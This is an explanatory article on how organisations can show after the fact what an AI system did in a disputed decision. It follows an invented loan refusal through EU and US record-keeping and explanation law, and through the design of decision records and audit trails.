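# Demonstrating After the Fact What an AI System Did in a Contested Decision

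## What counts as showing what an AI system did

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, which insurance claims to pay and which complaints to deal with first. When someone disputes one of these decisions, the organisation has to show what its system did in that case. This work borrows from auditing, law and computer forensics, and it depends on which records staff and software made at the time.

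In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan of €15,000 in March. The lender has bought an AI system from a software company. The system reads her application and bank statements, fetches her credit file, and produces a score out of 100 with a short written summary. The lender refuses anyone who scores under 60 unless a loan officer decides otherwise. She scores 54, an officer confirms the refusal, and she gets a letter. In December she challenges the decision because she thinks the system got her income wrong and doubts that anybody looked at her case.

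The lender can produce its AI policy, the charter of its AI committee, and a dashboard showing that the system's predictions were right 94 per cent of the time last year, all on the same afternoon. But none of these shows what the system did in her case. The policy describes what staff ought to do, and the charter describes who ought to supervise them. The dashboard gives only an average. An accuracy of 94 per cent over 20,000 predictions means 1,200 were wrong, and nobody can tell from the average which ones.

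### Documented and demonstrable compliance

The lender has documented compliance, which is evidence that rules, policies and controls exist on paper or in summary figures, but the applicant wants demonstrable compliance, the ability to show from checkable records what happened in a particular case.

A firm can easily have governance documents but no record of how a particular decision was made. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Project Zero for AI Governance* says that a committee that reviews a quarterly list of AI systems "is governing a document". Kostakis Bouzoukas, in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026), imagines a firm that uses AI to rank customer complaints, including complaints about safety. When a reviewer asks why one of them got a low priority, the firm hands over an ethics statement and a governance chart. It has no time-stamped record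 linking the complaint, the system's output, any human review and the final routing, so the reviewer has to rely on inference and on what people say happened. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, similarly describes organisations that readily say they govern their AI but grow less confident when someone asks for the version, inputs and controls behind one decision on a particular day.

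The problem is older than AI. In *Training Records and the Limits of Compliance Evidence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Thomas Loglisci observes that an inspector can learn from a training record that a session took place, who came and what it covered, but not how people work afterwards. He recommends reading existing records more carefully rather than producing more of them, which seems right for AI too. The lender's policy is good evidence of what management told staff to do, and the applicant needs it because she needs a stated rule to compare events against. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *about* a system (how people commissioned, built and tested it) from records *from* a system (what it did in use). A contested decision, meaning a particular outcome that involved an AI system and that someone disputes, usually calls for both.

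Even a separate record for every decision can be only documented compliance. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, read 25 of the statements that online platforms file in a public EU database when they restrict content. The database has a field for why the content falls under the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements did not give that reason in free text. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model did the grading with the author checking it, but the pattern fits common experience with compulsory forms. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the underlying mistake of assuming that a log holds the answer because the log exists.

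### The three things to show

To answer the applicant's challenge, the lender must show what the system's output was, what produced it, what the loan officer saw and did, and whether its controls were working. Controls are safeguards meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a second review, a filter or an alarm.

The output alone does not show how the system produced it. The lender, for example, may have kept the score of 54 but not the income figure that went into it. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the provider of a system that works in several steps can log enough to serve the purposes behind the EU's logging rules and still be unable to tell which step settled the outcome: a document the system fetched, another program it called, or the model itself.

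The officer's part is harder to recover because so little of it leaves a trace. A log line with her user name, the word "confirmed" and a time could equally come from an officer who read the bank statements for ten minutes or one who clicked through forty refusals in one morning. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar point about a bare action log, which holds only the action, its time and whether the system permitted it. An investigator cannot work out from such a log whether a human had the authority to step in, or enough time to use it.

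Suppose one of the lender's controls is that a second officer rereads the file whenever a refused applicant scores within ten points of the cut-off. Her score of 54 qualified her for that review. The policy shows that the rule existed, but showing that anyone followed it on her file in March requires separate evidence.

### The parts of the system, and who holds them

The model, the trained program that turns an input into an output, is only one part of what refused her, though people will say that "the algorithm" did. According to a recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, models need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become AI systems. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and says they will typically count as AI systems.

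Each part can change the result by itself. In the invented case, the software company built its product on a third firm's language model.

| Part | How it could change the applicant's result | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version in February gives her file 54, where the old one gave 61 | The model's developer |
| Instructions: standing text that directs the model | Someone adds a line about treating irregular income with caution, and freelancers' scores fall | The software company |
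| Settings: technical values, such as how many pages the system reads | A page limit cuts off the statements with her latest salary | The software company |
| Retrieved data: what the system fetches at that moment | Her credit file still lists a debt that she has paid | The credit bureau |
| Threshold: the cut-off that turns a score into an action | With a cut-off of 50 she gets the loan | The lender |
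| Screen: what the officer sees | The summary is in view, and the income figure is one click further on | The software company and the lender |

The system in force is the exact combination of parts running when the lender made the decision. Several of these parts may have changed by December, so a lender that reruns her application then may be testing a different system. It can also be hard to tell which parts belong to the system. Lowenstein Sandler describes a customer-service department where one tool drafts replies, another ranks customers by priority, and a script pushes refunds into the billing system. Together the three determine what each customer gets, though they may not be listed anywhere as a single AI system.

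The right-hand column of the table is a practical problem, and the law has names for the parties in it. The AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds its own or another company's model into its own system is a downstream provider. So the lender is a deployer and the software company is a provider. If the lender had built the system for its own use under its own name, it would be both. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that frameworks such as the Act seek to give model providers and system providers different obligations, so the boundary between model and system matters.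 These terms are already useful, although the Act's rules for the group of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Because of the split, the applicant's complaint goes to the company with the least technical evidence. The lender has the threshold, a record of the officer's click, and perhaps a copy of the input. Firms she has never dealt with have the model version and the instructions.

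### Reconstruction, explanation and being right

Reconstruction means establishing from records and tests what the system received, produced and caused in one case, whereas an explanation is an account of why the system produced that output. AEPROSER, a Spanish outsourcing association, asked for this distinction in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In the response, explainability concerns a model's behaviour and logic, while "reconstructibility" concerns recovering the chain that links data, models, decisions, human oversight and the people accountable.

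The lender can have evidence of what the system did without an explanation of why, or the reverse. If it runs March's system on March's input and gets 54 again, it has good evidence of what happened but may still not know why the score was not 64. Or it may apply an explanation tool to December's model and get a list of factors, even though that model did not make the decision.

Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of explanation: the steps that people and software took (process), the purpose and workings of the model in general (design), the data used to train and run it (data), the main factors behind the outcome (rationale), and the full inner mechanism (model). Reconstruction supplies the process and part of the data. US law entitles a refused mortgage applicant to the rationale, in the form of specific reasons, but not to the full mechanism. The lender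 cannot obtain either by asking a language model why it gave its answer, because Debevoise warns that the reply is almost certainly inaccurate.

Even a perfect explanation of the model could also give her only limited help. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or in the assumptions of those who designed the process. They borrow from English administrative law, where courts reviewing a public body generally ask whether the process was correct rather than whether the outcome was.

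Whether the outcome was right is a third question. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) separates it from reconstruction because the true outcome may become known only months after the decision, or never. When a lender refuses a loan, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the 94 per cent on the dashboard must come from people who got their loans. The lender can still judge whether its records are good enough to review the decision.

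A decision can be wrong even when the records show every step that led to it. For example, a file might show that the system refused a loan after reading a monthly salary of €3,200 as €320, which lets a reviewer find the mistake. In another case, the applicant really could not afford the loan, but the software company has overwritten the model and the lender kept only the word "refused". The refusal was correct, but nobody can now show how the lender reached it. Brandes warns that a false record can look as complete as a true one, so a reviewer has to compare it with something outside it, such as a second record that the decision-maker did not write.

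### When a control counts as working

Auditors of company accounts have long had to judge controls they did not see in action. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that regulates the auditors of listed companies, divides this judgement into two parts. Design effectiveness is whether a control would prevent or detect errors if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control worked as designed over the period in question and was carried out by someone with that authority and competence.

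The lender's second review could fail in its design or in its operation. The design is at fault if the second officer sees the same screen, with the same €320 on it, because she will agree with the first officer however careful she is. If she gets the original bank statements, the design may be sound, but the team may have skipped the reviews in March because it was short of staff. The lender cannot settle this by asking the team, because under the standard, inquiry alone is never sufficient evidence that a control is effective.

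Under the standard, an auditor can call a control effective even if it does not work every time. That is sensible for a year of accounts, but it means the lender could pass an honest audit of its second reviews for the whole year and still have missed the one on her file. She needs evidence about that file, and a good result for the year only makes it more likely that her second review was done.

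### How much to demand

There is a reasonable case against asking for all this everywhere. Records cost money to make and keep, and they are full of personal data about applicants and about the staff whose clicks the system logs. Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording raises fears of surveillance and can bury the useful information. People also change their behaviour when someone records it. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners who work with algorithmic systems, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues altering records in bulk to meet their targets and changing them back after the audit. But 58 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive.

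Another objection is that nobody asks this much of people. Debevoise doubts that a loan officer who turns someone down knows all the factors that influenced her, or how much each one mattered. This is a strong argument against demanding a full account of a model's inner mechanism, but a weaker one against reconstructing what the system did. A lawyer can still question the officer later, even if her memory is imperfect, but by then the software company may have replaced the model twice. An officer's bad habit also affects only the files she handles, while a wrong page limit in the software affects every applicant until someone notices. The objection has some force where a lender also keeps poor records of its human decisions, though the lender might respond by keeping better records of both.

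The usual reply is that higher stakes should require more evidence. Auditors already work this way. Under the PCAOB standard, they should obtain more evidence for controls that carry more risk. Bouzoukas would ask for a reconstructable file only where a model's output changes a consequential step. In some settings, he suggests 72 hours as a starting point for producing the file, adjusted for risk. Brandes would keep an ordinary log for routine events and fuller records for matters that were open to dispute and on which outsiders will rely. Lowenstein Sandler suggests starting with three to five kinds of decision that affect customers or employees in regulated or sensitive areas, such as lending. The lender has to decide in advance how much to record for each type of decision, because it cannot know in March which refused applicants will write in December.

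## Which laws require records and reasons

Several laws set a minimum for what the lender records. Some make a company keep records that only a regulator may inspect. Others entitle a refused applicant to reasons but leave the company to work out which records it needs in order to give those reasons. Anyone who disputes or defends a decision should first find out which laws applied on the day of the decision, whom they bind, and who may ask for what.

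### When the AI Act's rules start

The AI Act's rules on records and human oversight cover only high-risk systems, which the Act identifies in two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, mostly for stand-alone systems. Annex I lists product-safety laws, covering AI used as a safety component in products they regulate, such as medical devices. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

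The same regulation exempts many older systems. For a high-risk system already on the market before the start date, the Act binds the provider and deployer only if the design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that sold one copy in 2026 can keep selling the same design after 2027. The invented lender's system would probably be exempt at first. It might lose the exemption when the provider installs a new version of the model, like the one that moved the applicant's file from 61 to 54, but the two sides could argue at length about whether that change was significant. The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

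Some disputes fall outside these rules. Annex III covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not the handling of a claim for water damage. Cars come under a separate part of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly and future vehicle legislation is supposed to incorporate the rest. So if a driver disputes what an AI system did in a crash, any duty to keep logs has to come from vehicle law.

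### Event logs

The logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

The three purposes do not include answering one person's complaint, and Article 12 lists no specific items that a credit-scoring log must contain. A lender could arguably comply by logging errors, warnings and version changes but not the income figure behind a particular score. A regulator might reply that a misread income is the kind of risk the logs should reveal. The technical standards should eventually narrow this disagreement.

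The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a watch list. There the log must include at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

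With these four items, an investigator could find out which image led to a mistaken stop, which list the system compared it with, and who approved the match. The items do not include how close the match was, which software version made it, or what the people approving it saw on their screens.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the duty for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page has the one for deployers. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so a bank has to look up its retention period in that law.

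Each duty covers only the logs a company controls, so neither covers a log that only the developer of the underlying language model holds. The July regulation partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The software company in the invented case would therefore have to settle this in its contract with the model's developer before anyone complains.

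The applicant herself has no right under these articles to see the logs. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, a provider must give a competent authority access to them if it makes a reasoned request. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. The July regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. That power applies mainly where the same company or group made both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. It would not apply to the lender's system, which one company built on another's model.

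### Human oversight and serious incidents

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it properly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

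None of this requires anyone to record what an overseer saw or considered. The lender could satisfy Article 14 with a clear screen and a well-trained officer and still have only her click as evidence of the decision in March.

The Act protects some evidence after a serious incident, a category that includes deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report an incident within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities.

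This protection is narrow. It binds the provider, and this article no longer forbids the change once the provider has informed the authorities. A complaint about one loan would not normally trigger the protection unless it pointed to something like unlawful discrimination. So the software company could replace the model the week after the applicant complained, unless a contract or a court order stopped it.

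### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 is the part of the Act that covers individual decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies to decisions a deployer makes based on output from an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

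The right applies even if the machine did not decide alone, so it would cover a refusal that a loan officer confirmed. But it entitles people only to an explanation, not to the underlying records, and Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, maintains that the explanation must let consumers effectively challenge the decision (BEUC, 2026). That seems a fair test, because an applicant told only that "an AI system supported the assessment" has learned the system's role in some sense but could not point to a mistake.

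Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody can use it yet. According to Commission officials' slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), no system counts as high-risk until the Act's classification rules apply, so the right has no practical effect before then. The slides describe the proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same rules. The same reasoning would apply to the duty to report incidents, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page also dates from 2 August 2026. Someone who was refused a loan in March 2026 and complains this December therefore gets no help from either article.

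### What EU data protection law already requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences. The organisation normally has one month to reply.

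The word "solely" seemed to let lenders avoid the rule easily until the EU's Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will pay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and it pointed out that the bank had made the decision.

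The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges were also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

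In the invented case, the lender runs the system itself and one of its officers confirms the result, so *SCHUFA* does not settle the matter. Its reasoning still counts against a lender whose officers nearly always agree with the score. To argue that a person really decided, the lender needs evidence of what the officer did.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns what the affected person must be told. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. A Vienna court eventually asked the Court of Justice what counts as a sufficient explanation.

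The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to her data to reach the particular result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could, for example, tell the loan applicant that she would have scored 60 with a recorded income of €2,900. But it can only say this truthfully if it can still test the system that ran in March.

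The Court held that a company cannot refuse access simply because the information is a trade secret, and that national law may not exclude access as a general rule on that ground. The applicant does not automatically get to see everything, however. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much she may see. This is fairer than leaving the choice to the company, but it is slow for a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

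Some lawyers doubt that Article 86 will add much to this. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a piece arguing that the article remains secondary to the GDPR right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Its main advantage is that it covers decisions in which a person played a real part. For consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers those decisions too. From 20 November 2026, it gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The GDPR may also change, since the Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025. Anyone relying on the two rulings will need to check whether the EU has adopted it.

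### Reasons and records in the United States

US law on refused credit is older and in some ways more practical. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It may not just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used. If the system had read the applicant's salary as €320, "insufficient income" would be an accurate reason, and she would see at once that something had gone wrong.

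The official commentary on Regulation B also covers cases where a score falls in a middle band and a person then assesses the file. If that person refuses the loan, the reasons given to the applicant must come from both the scoring and the human assessment. A lender that recorded only "confirmed" would have trouble giving those reasons honestly. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes, such as a paid debt listed as unpaid.

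Regulation B requires the lender, for 25 months after telling a consumer the outcome, to keep the application, the recorded information it used to evaluate the application, and the notice stating its reasons. If the lender learns that an enforcement agency is investigating it or that the applicant has sued, it must keep these records until the investigation or lawsuit is over. Because these duties apply to each application, they are more useful in a dispute than a general duty to log events. The salary figure that the system extracted seems to count as information the lender used, but the model version and the standing instructions fit that description less clearly.

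California has the most explicit rule about AI data, though it covers only employment. Regulations by the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep automated-decision data for four years after the record is made or the decision is taken, whichever is later. This data includes the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for that employer. The regulations don't give a rejected job applicant a general right to an explanation, but if she brings a discrimination claim three years later, the employer should still have the score and the data behind it.

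Colorado is about to go further with SB 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026. It replaces the state's AI Act of 2024, which regulated high-risk systems in general and was weeks from taking effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies to consequential decisions about consumers that automated tools "materially influence". It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the law applies to financial services and healthcare organisations, and compares its consumer rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

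The replacement moves away from documented compliance. It drops the requirements for internal governance and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It instead imposes duties at the point of decision. A news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, lists notice before use, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data, meaningful human review, and three years of record-keeping. The state's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the day the law starts, so companies may have little time to learn exactly which records they must keep for three years.

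### Disputes that come late

The table shows what records each law would still require someone to keep if the loan applicant had written fourteen months after the refusal instead of nine. This assumes that the law covered the decision and that no investigation or lawsuit had begun earlier.

| Law | Who must keep records | Minimum period | Position after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months; banks follow financial services law | The logs may lawfully be gone |
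| GDPR | No specific duty to keep decision logs | None | She can still ask, but the lender may have little left to answer from |
| US Regulation B | Creditor | 25 months | The lender must still have the application, the information it used and its reasons |
| California employment rules | Employer | Four years | The employer must still have the system's input and output data |
| Colorado's new law | Deployer | Three years | The deployer must still have the records the law requires |

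Under the AI Act's six-month minimum, the lender could have deleted the logs by September, so even the applicant who wrote in December would have been too late. But the Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, and six months seems too short for a system that refuses loans if people regularly challenge those refusals after a year. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but it leaves room for keeping data that an organisation needs to defend legal claims. The lender should therefore work out how long such claims can take to arrive, choose a period to match, and record its reasons.

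An older ruling suggests that deleting records quickly may itself create legal problems. In *Rijkeboer* (C-553/07, 2009), a Dutch man asked his city which organisations had received his personal data over the previous two years. The city could answer only for the last year because it had deleted the older entries, though it kept the data itself for much longer. The Court of Justice held that this did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. The case was decided under the GDPR's predecessor and did not involve AI, but an applicant could make a similar argument against a lender that keeps her application for ten years and the record of how it was used for only six months.

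Nobody has to record what the officer saw, so a longer retention period would not help. The biometric list includes the names of the people who verified a match, and California's definition covers the system's output data, but neither mentions what was on the officer's screen. Yet the applicant's rights can depend on the officer's role in the decision. If the lender claims that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply because a person made the decision, it may have to prove that person's role with a record that none of these laws expressly requires.

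## What to record when the decision is made

The laws on records let the lender choose most of what it saves, but it has to choose before anyone complains. Some evidence from March will survive until December without special effort. The lender still has the application form, and the applicant can download her bank statements again. But the credit bureau may have corrected the paid debt in her file, so a fresh copy would differ from the one the system fetched. The software company has probably edited its instructions since then, and the model's developer may have withdrawn the model. If chance played a part in the score, nobody can find out later unless the software saved the details at the time.

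Gaps in the record also make the surviving evidence less useful. Suppose a woman says the model misread her salary, and the lender can prove which version ran in March but has lost the input text. The lender can describe how that version usually handles similar applications, but it can't show whether the model misread her salary.

### The decision record

A decision record is a time-stamped account of one decision's input, output, human action and result. The table shows what the lender could have recorded in March and why someone might need it in December.

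| Field | Entry for the March refusal | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and clock | Application number, a unique number for this run, 09:15:22 UTC | Do entries from different firms concern the same decision, and in what order did things happen? |
| Raw input | The form and bank statements as received, and the figures the system extracted | Did the system have the right facts and read them correctly? |
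| Retrieved documents | The credit file as fetched that morning | Did it rely on wrong or outdated data from elsewhere? |
| Full instructions | The complete text that went to the model | Did somebody's wording count against her? |
| Model and build | Exact version of the model and of the software around it | Which system would a test have to use? |
| Settings and random seed | Page limit, degree of randomness, seed | Did a setting cut off her latest salary, and could chance have moved the score? |
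| Output before and after filtering | Score and summary as generated, then as delivered | Did the model or a filter produce what the officer received? |
| Threshold | 60 | Did the lender apply the cut-off in force that day? |
| Routing | Sent to an officer, second review required | Did the file go to the people who should have had it? |
| Action taken | Officer confirmed at 10:02 UTC, letter sent the next day | What happened to her, and did anyone depart from the output? |

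A time recorded without its time zone can be ambiguous when two firms compare their records. The lender's office runs on Central European Time, and the software company's servers run on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is an hour behind in early March. Suppose that at 09:40 UTC on the day of the refusal, someone at the software company adds the line about treating irregular income with caution. A time recorded only as "10:15" could mean 10:15 in the lender's office, 25 minutes before the change, or 10:15 UTC, 35 minutes after it. Including the UTC offset in every timestamp prevents this, provided the clocks are right.

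The lender needs to keep both the bank statements and the figures the system extracted from them. Only by comparing the two can it tell that the system misread a salary of €3,200 as €320.

A lender or its supplier can easily save only part of the instructions. Software usually assembles the text for a language model from a template, the customer's data and any documents it has fetched, and it may shorten the result to fit a length limit. The template's version number therefore isn't enough to establish what the model received. The lender or supplier should save the final text, or every piece along with the version of the program that joined them.

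A model's name may also fail to identify the version used. Suppliers often offer a general name that always refers to their newest version, so the name in the lender's contract could mean one model in January and another in March. The record should include the exact version that the supplier's service reports with each answer. If the service reports none, the software should write "not available", because a blank could also mean that the logging failed.

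Settings matter because language models usually choose each word, or piece of a word, partly by chance. One setting, the temperature, controls how often the model picks less likely words. The random seed is a number that fixes the starting point for these choices. Saving the seed does not guarantee the same output later, but without the settings the lender cannot fairly test whether 54 was a typical score for her file.

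Filters can hide problems as well as prevent them. Suppose the model infers poor health from pharmacy payments in the applicant's bank statements and includes this in its summary, but a filter deletes the mention before the officer sees it. If the lender keeps only the filtered summary, it loses the best evidence that health information may have influenced the score. If it keeps only the unfiltered summary, it may wrongly conclude that the officer read about the applicant's health.

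The threshold and the routing are usually stored in the lender's own software, where staff can overwrite them. A lender that has since lowered its cut-off to 50 could not explain an earlier refusal at 54 without a record of the old cut-off. The routing entry also helps to reveal missing work. If the record has "second review required" but no entry from a second officer, an investigator knows to check whether the second review took place. The information on the first officer's screen needs to be recorded separately.

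The software should save the record before the letter goes out, and the lender has to decide in advance what happens if saving fails. A lender can normally let a loan application wait an hour while someone repairs the logging, whereas a shop that recommends films can carry on without a record.

### The record of the system in force

Most of the 20,000 decisions in a year use the same instructions, settings and model, so the lender and its supplier can store each version once and put only its version number in the decision record. This works if they keep each old version for as long as they keep the decision records that refer to it, and if even a small correction gets a new version number.

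Someone also has to record who changed the system and with whose permission. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an audit trail for this purpose: a chronological set of records, protected against unnoticed change, that links technical events to the people who approved them. Their framework follows a system through five stages, and each one adds something to the trail:

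- **Building the base model:** the sources of the training data, the training set-up, the test results and the decision to release it.
- **Choosing a base model:** its exact version, how the organisation obtained it, any restrictions on its use, and who is responsible for it.
- **Adapting and testing it:** versions of the extra training data, instructions and searchable documents, what the tests covered, and who approved the release on what conditions.
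- **Putting it into use:** which version went live where and when, with which settings, for which users, and who could change it or restore an earlier version.
- **Running it:** regular checks, complaints, incidents and updates, with the reason and approval for each update.

They illustrate it with an invented bank whose chatbot, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages, while human loan officers still decide who gets a loan. After a risk committee approves a supplier's model and the training data, the bank trains the model further on customer service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. Engineers connect it to the product catalogue so it can look up current rates. They then turn it on for some web and mobile users with a feature flag, a switch that changes what chosen users get without a new software release.

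Months after a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer, a loan officer passes on a complaint. The customer followed the advice, but the bank's underwriters said the mortgage was unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was answering customers at the time, what instructions it had, and whether anybody had approved that use. According to Ojewale and colleagues, many organisations have this information scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

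With an audit trail, an investigator could pull up every event for this chatbot around the date of the conversation. Deployment and rollout events would show which groups of users had it, configuration events would show the instructions and settings in use, and approval events would show who had allowed the launch. The rollout events are especially important because, with a feature flag, two customers who asked the same question on the same afternoon might have been using different systems. The bank could not determine from the date alone which system this customer had, so the decision record should include the state of each feature flag for that user.

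The framework treats each human decision as a separate event. An approval authorises something, such as a new dataset or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from normal controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a signed statement, for instance that testing is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the versions it covers and any conditions.

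In the loan case, suppose the software company released its February model before finishing the tests on people with irregular income, and a manager signed a waiver that expired on 1 March. The trail would show that the system was running without valid permission when it scored the applicant, but not that the missing tests affected her score. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit, and say that a trail establishes the order of events but not what caused what.

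Their design also identifies the system better than it preserves one customer's case. Every event has shared fields that identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but an identifier for an individual decision would have to go in a free-form field. Their small working prototype logs hashes of each request and response (short fingerprints computed from the text), with an optional preview that the bank can redact. A bank that kept nothing more could prove which version of BankGPT was running but could not read the advice it gave. In this dispute, the bank would need the fuller logs that the design allows to be kept elsewhere under stricter access rules. Nobody has yet tried the prototype on a real complaint.

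### Logs for engineers and records for examiners

The logs that most software already produces are not designed for examining a contested decision, though engineers tend to assume they will do. Engineers use logs to find out why a service is slow or has crashed, so they can save one request in a hundred, delete everything after a month, and write messages that make sense only alongside the program code. An outside examiner needs a record of the disputed request, perhaps years later, that makes sense without the code or the people who wrote it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents do inside companies, Tallam argues that audit records should be designed as evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders, rather than being ordinary logs relabelled for compliance.

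In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) similarly distinguishes recording an event from recording a decision. An event log might show that an agent used a summarising tool at 10:15. A decision record would also show that the agent's software had rejected one alternative because it wasn't trusted enough and another because it would have processed the data in the wrong region. Brain API is a proposed software layer that chooses between such options and saves a "decision artifact". In the full design, this artifact holds the request, the versions of the rules, the circumstances at the time, the options considered, the chosen plan, the rejected options with reasons, and the ranking that decided the choice.

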